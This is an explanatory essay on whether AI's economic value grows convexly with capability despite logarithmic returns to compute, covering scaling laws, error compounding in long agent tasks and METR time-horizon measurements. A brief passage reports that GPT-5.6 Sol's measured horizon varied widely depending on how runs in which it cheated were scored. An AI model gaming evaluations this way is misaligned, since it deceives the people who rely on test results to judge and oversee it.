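# Whether the economic value of AI is convex in capability despite logarithmic returns to compute

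## The claim and the two curves it joins

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, improve when their developers use more computing power, or compute. Training compute goes into building a model, and inference compute into running it. Capability means how well a system performs on a stated test. On many such tests, each tenfold increase in compute has added roughly the same amount to the score, a pattern called logarithmic returns. Taken alone, this pattern makes spending more look unattractive, since each further step up costs ten times as much as the one before.

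Developers and their investors have kept spending, and they usually defend this by arguing that the economic value of AI is convex in capability, meaning that each equal gain in capability adds more value than the last. For example, a system that gets one document in ten wrong needs a person to check every document. A somewhat better system may need no checker, so a small gain in accuracy could save a whole salary. Whether this defence works depends on how two curves combine, one relating compute to capability and the other relating capability to value.

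### Altman's three observations

The best-known statement of the defence is "Three Observations", a blog post that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published on 9 February 2025. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute, and that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. He also wrote that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", and concluded from this that there was no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

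The evidence for these statements varies widely. For the logarithm, Altman cited scaling laws, which researchers have measured over many orders of magnitude. For falling prices, he cited what OpenAI charged for successive models. He gave no measurement for the super-exponential value. The post's closest thing to an argument is a thought experiment about a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. Altman asked readers to imagine a thousand such agents, or a million. But the total value of the copies grows at most about linearly with their number. Any convexity has to come earlier, when the system becomes good enough to do the engineer's work.

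Some users describe a point of that kind. In January 2026 the developer Simon Willison wrote that incremental improvements had moved GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two models from late 2025, across "an invisible capability line", after which they could solve many much harder coding problems. This is one experienced programmer's impression, and he doesn't estimate the economic value of solving those problems, but it illustrates what users would experience if the claim were true.

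### Logarithmic returns and the scaling laws

Scaling laws are curves that researchers fit to the results of training many models of different sizes. They usually track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first and largest stage of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of about 0.92.

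Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, points out in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that a model's error falls slowly as compute grows. In the scaling law he discusses, the remaining error is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. Ten times the compute leaves 10^−0.05, or 89%, of the error, and a thousand times the compute leaves 71%. Halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Ord's paradox is that the scaling law behind the expansion of AI spending appears to imply very poor returns to scale, yet the models that came out of that expansion got much better.

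Strictly, the law is a power law, not a logarithm. Because the exponent is so small, the two are hard to tell apart over a few orders of magnitude. Successive tenfold increases in compute remove about 11, 10 and 9 per cent of the original error, which are nearly equal steps. The match becomes exact if capability is defined as the negative logarithm of the error, because each tenfold increase in compute then adds the same amount. Altman's premise is therefore a fair summary of the scaling laws, provided that the training recipe stays the same and only compute changes.

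### Joining the curves

Let C stand for compute and c for capability, on a scale where returns are logarithmic:

c = a ln C

The constant a fixes how many points a given proportional increase in compute buys. Suppose now that value V grows exponentially with capability:

V = e^(bc)

The constant b fixes how fast value grows with each point. Putting the first expression into the second gives

V = e^(ab ln C) = C^(ab)

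The exponential cancels the logarithm, so value is a power of compute with exponent ab. This exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in value that goes with a one per cent change in compute. If ab is 0.3, one per cent more compute raises value by about 0.3 per cent. Returns to compute are then diminishing, even though value is exponential in capability. Returns are constant if ab equals 1, and each additional unit of compute adds more value than the one before only if ab is above 1.

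If convexity is weaker, with value equal to the square of capability, the elasticity of value with respect to compute falls towards zero as compute grows. Substituting the logarithm for capability gives V = (a ln C)², whose elasticity is 2/ln C. That is 0.87 at C = 10 and 0.29 at C = 1,000. The elasticity also falls towards zero if value is the cube of capability or any other fixed power.

The table shows calculations for these cases. Each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points of capability, a unit of compute costs one unit of money, and all three versions of value start at 100.

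| Compute, and its cost | Capability | Value as capability squared | Value doubling every 10 points | Value rising twentyfold every 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 400 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 900 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 800,000 |

In the squared column, the successive gains are 300, 500 and 700. They grow, as convexity requires, but the extra costs are 90, 900 and 9,000, so only the first step, from 10 to 100 units of compute, returns more than it costs. The same is true of the doubling column, even though it is exponential, with ab equal to 0.30. The last column, where ab is 1.3, is the only one in which every step returns more than it costs, and the margin widens with each step.

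So convexity in capability does not by itself justify endless tenfold increases in spending. For that, value has to grow at least exponentially with capability, and fast enough that ten times the compute brings at least ten times the value. With Ord's exponent, and capability defined as the negative logarithm of the error, a is 0.05, so b would have to be 20. Each one per cent cut in a model's prediction error would then have to raise its value by about 22 per cent, and halving the error would have to make the model a million times as valuable.

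Altman's claim that value is super-exponential in capability is stronger than a claim that it is exponential. If V = e^(bc²), for example, the elasticity is 2abc, which rises with capability and eventually passes 1. Read literally, the claim therefore implies that returns to compute eventually become increasing, but it doesn't specify at what level of capability. If diminishing returns last a long time before that point, an investor may run out of money.

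However, an elasticity below 1 can still justify several more tenfold increases in spending if value is already far above cost. If value doubles with each tenfold increase, another increase is worthwhile whenever current value is more than nine times current spending. A developer whose models were worth fifty times their cost could sensibly make two such increases, which would lower the ratio to ten and then to two, but a third would lose money. A few years of exponentially rising investment are therefore compatible with diminishing returns, and companies' continued investment is weak evidence for convexity. It is weaker still because Altman's claim is about value to society, while a company collects only its share as revenue. He has since called increasing compute "the literal key to increasing revenue", a claim that needs evidence from sales.

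### The choice of unit

The discussion so far has assumed a scale for capability, but capability has no natural unit. Suppose a model's accuracy on a test rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. Its gains shrink when measured by accuracy, from nine points to less than one, but grow when measured by one divided by the error rate, which goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000. The logarithm of that last measure rises in equal steps. A curve showing the same economic value will therefore bend upwards much more sharply when plotted against accuracy than against the inverse error rate.

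Recent progress looks steepest when measured by time horizon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of software tasks. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against the human times. The system's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which that curve gives a 50% success rate. METR's estimates run from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. METR originally estimated that horizons double every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the organisation's early 2026 update, the doubling time among recent models was about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

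Another measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's list of frontier models, GPT-5, from August 2025, scores exactly 150, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scores 158.55. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* cites Epoch's figure of 16.6 points a year for the frontier trend. If a company's revenue rose in exact proportion to the time horizon of its models, a plot of revenue against time horizon would be a straight line, with no convexity. But the same revenue would grow tenfold with every 17 points or so on the index, and Altman's defenders could call it exponential.

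The steps on both scales are also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on the scale. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The fourth measure, an index built from a coding test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, fitted a single straight line throughout.

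The contrast is even greater for pretraining loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet GPT-5.2 is one of the two models that Willison saw cross a threshold.

The claim that value is convex in capability therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the scale for capability. The joined curve does not depend on that scale, because it relates compute, measured in operations, directly to value, measured in money. Its elasticity, ab, is the number that matters for spending decisions, and estimates of a and b are useful only if both use the same measure of capability.

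### The logarithmic premise in 2026

Altman's logarithm describes how capability grows with compute when methods stay fixed, but methods have improved. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay revised in February 2026, collects several estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed halves about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. An academic estimate is about 3 a year, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4.

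In the notation above, an efficiency factor E multiplies compute, so that c = a ln(EC). If E triples in a year, capability rises by nearly half as much as it would from a tenfold increase in compute. The elasticity of value with respect to purchased compute is still ab, so better algorithms raise the value curve without making it convex. They do leave more room for spending, because they raise the ratio of value to cost. In the example where value doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, one such increase cuts that ratio by a factor of five, and efficiency would have to triple every year for about five years to restore it.

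This clean separation fails if algorithms work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and 4 in one that uses 100,000 times the compute. Across that range, each tenfold increase in compute would yield about 11 per cent more capability than the plain law predicts. The constant a would then depend on how research and scale interact, and an outsider who saw only the results could not easily separate their effects.

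In November 2026 new data challenged the premise more directly. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed the measure as a common yardstick for AI developers. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of the announcement, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Converted to probabilities, these losses mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%, a total gain of ten percentage points.

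*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. In a rough calculation with Ord's exponent, starting from a loss of 0.9, the earlier pace corresponds to compute growing about 1.6-fold a year and the later pace to about 45-fold.

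OpenAI's chart does not show that logarithmic returns have ended, because its horizontal axis is the date rather than training compute. Raschka has said he would love to see the same chart plotted against training compute. Without that version, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum commenter gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In early 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. On this account, the steep section shows OpenAI catching up with a curve it had fallen behind.

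Anthropic's record fits that explanation reasonably well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. METR's reading of the curve appears in a Swedish news report, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps because it had kept declining in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. In the same report, METR puts OpenAI's speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

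Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of measurement. One reason to doubt the chart is that the test text is code, and recent models train on more code than earlier ones did. Ivanov's results count against this concern. He measured loss on web text, code and miscellaneous text for 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, and the choice of text made little difference to his findings. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the older part of the record but could not produce a break in 2026.

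Loss leaves out much of what makes current models useful, which is the larger problem with using these data to revise Altman's logarithm. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Ivanov finds that, at a fixed loss, the models in his sample gained 6.9 index points a year, about half the pace of the best downloadable models overall.

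In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss was falling several times faster, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index showed a break in trend, Techkoll reports. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. When joining the two curves, an analyst who measures capability by loss would therefore conclude that OpenAI's rate of progress jumped about sevenfold in February 2026, while one who uses either index would see no jump.

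## How small gains in step accuracy lengthen the tasks an agent can finish

One proposed reason for convexity is that errors compound. Most benchmarks consist of short questions, while paid work tends to involve many steps that depend on one another. An AI agent, which carries out a task through a series of actions, can be very accurate on each step and still fail most long tasks. When its accuracy per step is already high, a small further gain can let it finish much longer tasks.

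### The compounding rule

Let p be step accuracy, the probability that the agent gets a single step right. If every step has to be right, the probability of finishing a task of n steps is p multiplied by itself n times:

P(success) = p^n

To find the length of task that the agent finishes with probability s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n ln p = ln s, and therefore

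n = ln s / ln p

At a step accuracy of 99%, for example, the agent has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising step accuracy p from 90% to 99% adds about 62 steps to the 50% length. Raising it from 99.9% to 99.99%, a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point, adds more than 6,200. Length is therefore strongly convex in accuracy. But it is nearly linear in the inverse of the error rate when p is close to 1, because ln p is then close to −(1 − p) and the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate tenfold lengthens the tasks an agent can finish about tenfold.

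Requiring a higher success rate shortens the tasks an agent can finish by a factor that doesn't depend on its step accuracy. The longest task it can finish 99% of the time is 1/69 as long as the longest it can finish 50% of the time, so any improvement in step accuracy lengthens both by the same proportion.

The rule depends on three assumptions set out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026): accuracy is the same at every step, errors at different steps are independent, and the agent never recovers from an error.

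### LeCun's pessimistic version

In March 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula to argue that language models are a dead end, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time and takes its own earlier output as input. If each token has a probability e of leading outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows. LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. By September 2025 his slide included the condition "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

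With an error rate of 1% per token, LeCun's formula gives an output an even chance of still being correct after 69 tokens, or about 50 words. Language models plainly do better than that. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points to coherent multi-page outputs and proposes that most of the risk of error lies in a small share of key tokens. If the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, accuracy falls much more slowly than the formula implies.

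The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a defender of LeCun who wrote that halving the error rate would be "a truly outstanding feat" but would merely double the length of coherent text. Optimists rely on the same arithmetic but disagree with the defender about how hard it is to halve the error rate and how much a doubling is worth. A commenter on the post also rejected the premise that errors only accumulate, since a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it.

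### The running-sum experiment

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the formula to argue for investment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They argue that benchmarks of short tasks make progress look slower than it is, because accuracy flattens out where task length rises fastest. To illustrate this, they calculated the step accuracy needed to match METR's finding that time horizons double every seven months. If the task length an agent can finish half the time starts at one step, accuracy must rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96% over four doublings, so a chart of accuracy would show a slowdown while task length kept doubling.

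However, the calculation assumes that length grows exponentially. It shows that this growth is compatible with flattening accuracy, but doesn't explain why the error rate should keep halving every seven months. In their abstract, Sinha and colleagues describe the improvements in length as exponential, but the relation they derive is hyperbolic, because length is proportional to one divided by the error rate.

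Their experiments test whether models can carry out a long task when they already know how to do it. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives a word and must look up the number and add it to a running sum. Because the model is given both the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge (their values), a wrong total is a failure of execution.

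The researchers first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having answered every turn correctly. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to fall to a 50% chance. Falling that far by turn 15 means an average step accuracy of at most about 95.5%, so these models must have become less accurate as they went along.

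Larger models lasted for more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish. Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law, though, because they had at most four sizes per family. They also tested the parts of the task separately. Models could look up numbers, or add pairs of numbers, almost perfectly over long runs, but they made more mistakes when they also had to keep track of a changing total.

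### Self-conditioning

Accuracy might fall during a run because the model has more text to handle. It might also fall because seeing its own earlier mistakes makes the model more likely to make new ones. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

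When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more errors into the history. Larger model size helped only with the effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained mistakes. One error therefore makes the next more likely, which violates the assumption of independence.

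Reasoning models, which Sinha and colleagues call thinking models, did not have this weakness. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may train the models to pursue success instead of continuing the pattern in front of them, or that it may help to remove the reasoning from earlier turns from view. Simpler remedies worked less well. Prompting the Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not fix the problem, and telling models to recheck their previous total had mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

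More realistic tasks show signs of the same effect. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps count as correct in such tasks is subjective.

Other experiments also find that accuracy falls with length. *LongProc* (2025) extrapolated from outputs of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, assuming a constant error rate, and most models did worse than the extrapolation at greater lengths. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks starts to drop faster than independent errors would imply, typically at lengths between 10 and 300. Models can take in 100,000 tokens or more, so they had not reached their input limit. If p comes from a test of short tasks, the compounding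 rule overstates how long a task such models can finish.

### How far the 2025 models got

In a last experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps in a single turn, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six steps.

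Under the compounding rule, GPT-5's score corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps (99.990% step accuracy) and Claude 4 Sonnet's to one in about 1,940 (99.948%). On a test of 1,000 separate steps, each would most likely make one mistake or none, so their scores would barely differ, yet GPT-5 finishes tasks five times as long. This is the paper's best evidence that short benchmarks can miss large differences in the length of task a model can finish.

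These scores date from 2025, and the companies have since released newer models. The researchers also note that, for any model, success at their synthetic task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Real agents choose among many actions of varying difficulty, and more than one plan may be correct. The scoring also gives no credit to a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it. In theory, a model could learn to add a list of numbers in parallel instead of step by step, so the single-turn test may not stay informative. The researchers therefore repeated it with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and got similar results.

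### Repairing errors

An agent can fix many of its mistakes, as a programmer fixes code that fails a test. Miranda proposes a model in which an agent that has gone wrong has some chance of getting back on track at each step. If the chance of going wrong is 1% per step and the chance of recovering is 10%, the probability of being on track settles at about 91% as the task gets longer, whereas without recovery it would fall towards zero. Miranda presents this as a hypothesis to test on systems with a reliable checker, such as the proof-checking language Lean.

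Some errors are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If an agent repairs a share q of its errors and each of the others ruins the task, the 50% length becomes roughly

n = 0.69 / ((1 − p)(1 − q))

An agent that errs on one step in a hundred but repairs nine out of ten errors can finish tasks about as long as one that errs on one step in a thousand and repairs none. The two kinds of improvement multiply, so an agent that halves both its error rate and the share of errors it fails to repair can finish tasks four times as long.

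Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, lengthened the tasks an agent could finish without improving the model. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs, with 20 disks and more than a million moves. It asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move in a separate call, and repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.

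If a model is right with probability p and a wrong answer has to lead by k votes to win, the vote picks the correct move with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a required lead of k = 3 votes, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the chance of failing the whole million-move puzzle is about one in a thousand. Without voting, the chance of finishing would be practically zero. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so total cost grows slightly faster than task length.

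These returns are far better than those from training a larger model, but they depend on strict conditions. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves in advance. Voting works only if the correct answer is more likely than any wrong one and repeated attempts don't tend to fail in the same place. Majority voting barely helped in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task. One likely reason is that MAKER gave each call only the current position and the last move, whereas the running-sum models' context included their whole history, mistakes included.

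On open-ended work, agents that can revise their solutions still get diminishing returns from longer runs. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks that give feedback as the agent works. Between an early checkpoint and the end of the run, average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9 out of 100, while the share of models still making progress on a task fell from 83% to 48%. In a replay of the recorded runs, a rule for stopping unpromising ones early saved about a third of the time and lowered the score by only 2 to 3 per cent.

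### From compute to length

Each row of the table above requires a tenfold cut in the error rate, so the case for investment depends on how much compute that cut takes. Suppose the error rate is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute. The length of the tasks an agent can finish is inversely proportional to the error rate, so it grows in proportion to C^α. With Ord's exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute would make those tasks only 12% longer.

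If value is proportional to task length and capability is again the negative logarithm of the error rate, compounding makes b only 1 in the joined curve. Ord's exponent requires b to be 20, so compounding alone cannot turn logarithmic returns into exponential growth.

Ord's exponent describes errors in predicting text, which may fall more slowly than errors in the steps of a task. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, looked at benchmark accuracy directly. In 130 training experiments they found that

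−ln p = A / C^α

where p is now accuracy on a benchmark, and A and α differ from one benchmark to another. If each question counts as a step, substituting this into n = ln s / ln p makes length exactly proportional to C^α. The fitted curves predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute to within about two percentage points on average. They cover only the pretraining stage, with a fixed recipe, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites several papers in which forecasts of this general kind fail.

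In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated the exponent relating training compute to METR's time horizon, which measures task length in human working time instead of steps. They compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are the same but training compute differs. One per cent more compute was associated with a horizon about 0.45 per cent longer. At that rate, ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute. These returns are diminishing, but they are much better than Ord's exponent implies. The evidence is thin, since it covers only two families and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The curve also shows some sign of flattening at the top.

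Task horizons grew exponentially because both compute and the efficiency of algorithms did. With an elasticity of 0.45, METR's seven-month doubling requires the product of the two, called effective compute, to grow about 14-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3.5 to better algorithms, with wide uncertainty, which leaves a factor of roughly four for compute.

Researchers also need compute to discover better algorithms, because they have to run experiments. If compute is the main limit on those discoveries, which Whitfill and colleagues assume but call contestable, a developer's total research compute accounts for both factors. The horizons of OpenAI's models grew at nearly the same rate as its total research compute from 2018 to 2025, which would put the overall elasticity close to 1. If so, slower growth in compute would delay progress considerably. Under OpenAI's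 own spending projections, a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 in the researchers' model, instead of 2029 on the earlier trend.

### From length to value

Sinha and colleagues observe that employers often pay people for their time, and suggest that task length may therefore be a better guide to economic value than accuracy on short tasks. Taken literally, this makes value proportional to length. At a constant wage of $60 an hour, an agent replaces $60 of labour by completing a one-hour task and $120 by completing a two-hour task. The elasticity of value with respect to compute then equals that of length, which is about 0.45 for training compute alone and about 1 on the broader accounting. For value to grow as fast as training compute alone, every doubling of length would have to multiply value by about 4.6.

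Even an estimate that the agent's value doubles may be too high. If an employer can split a two-hour task into two one-hour tasks, an agent limited to one-hour tasks could already do both, so the longer horizon saves no additional wages. The longer horizon adds value only where work is hard to divide, and how much it adds depends on how many paid hours that work takes up.

If an agent's value grows faster than the length of the tasks it can finish, the extra value must come from something other than the hours of work it replaces. Longer tasks may command higher wages, or they may reduce the time people spend handing over work. Suppose an employee who earns $60 an hour needs 45 minutes to explain a task of any length to an agent. The agent then saves $15 on a one-hour task, $75 on a two-hour task, $195 on a four-hour task and $435 on an eight-hour task. The first doubling multiplies the saving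 by 5, the second by 2.6 and the third by 2.2. The saving rises faster than task length, but mainly when tasks are just long enough to make the agent worth using. For longer tasks, it becomes nearly proportional to length.

A larger jump in value is possible if the agent becomes reliable enough to work without a supervisor, because the employer then also saves the cost of checking. But few employers would leave an agent unsupervised on tasks it fails half the time. If they insist on 99% success, an agent with a step accuracy of 99.99% can take on tasks of only about 100 steps, compared with 6,931 steps at 50% success.

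## How success rates fall with task length in measured data

The compounding rule predicts how quickly an agent's success rate should fall as tasks get longer. Researchers at METR and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have measured this fall, and their results differ widely. Both groups plot a success-duration curve, which shows an AI system's success rate against the time each task takes a human, with time on a logarithmic scale.

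Both groups measure the steepness of the curve in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 88% has 2 and 98% has 4. On METR's software tasks, a typical model's log-odds fall by about 2.0 with each tenfold increase in task length. In MIT's survey of text-based work, they fall by 0.27.

| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Success rate at a slope of 2.0 | Success rate at a slope of 0.27 |
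|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 98% | 63% |
| One tenth | 88% | 57% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times | 12% | 43% |
| A hundred times | 2% | 37% |

Suppose a new model has a 50% horizon ten times as long as its predecessor's. On the steep curve, success rises from 50% to 88% on tasks at the old horizon, and from 12% to 50% on tasks ten times longer. On the flat curve, success rises by seven percentage points on both groups of tasks. Small gains can turn whole classes of work from failure to success only if the curve looks more like METR's.

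### METR's method

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people a few seconds, and the longest take 30 hours. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times. For 21 tasks with no successful human time, the researchers estimated the length. Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and automatic scoring marked every run as a success or a failure.

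For each agent, the researchers fit the curve

log-odds of success = β (log₁₀ h − log₁₀ t)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the slope. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. Once h and β are known, the horizon at any other success rate p follows from

t_p = h × 10^(−L/β), with L = ln(p / (1 − p))

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the log-odds of success fall by an average of roughly 0.6 with each doubling of task length, or 2.0 with each tenfold increase. At that rate, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' direct measurements, in which 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

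The two horizons also grew at almost the same rate between 2019 and 2025, doubling every 204 days at 80% success and every 207 days at 50%. The curve therefore moved towards longer tasks without changing its shape much. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at 95% success or above.

### Recent horizons

METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column below follows from the two horizons and the formula above.

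| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope per tenfold increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 1.7 |
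| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.9 |

Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. An employer who can tolerate frequent failures would prefer Opus, while one who needs four successes in five might prefer Gemini. However, the difference may be noise, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours. METR (2026) compared several ways of fitting the curve, and the one that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same slope.

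METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measured time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, and only five of the 228 tasks take a human that long. The results can also depend heavily on how cheating is scored. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those runs excluded and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

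The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

In November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A long time horizon on automatically scored software tasks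 therefore may not carry over to work where success is harder to define.

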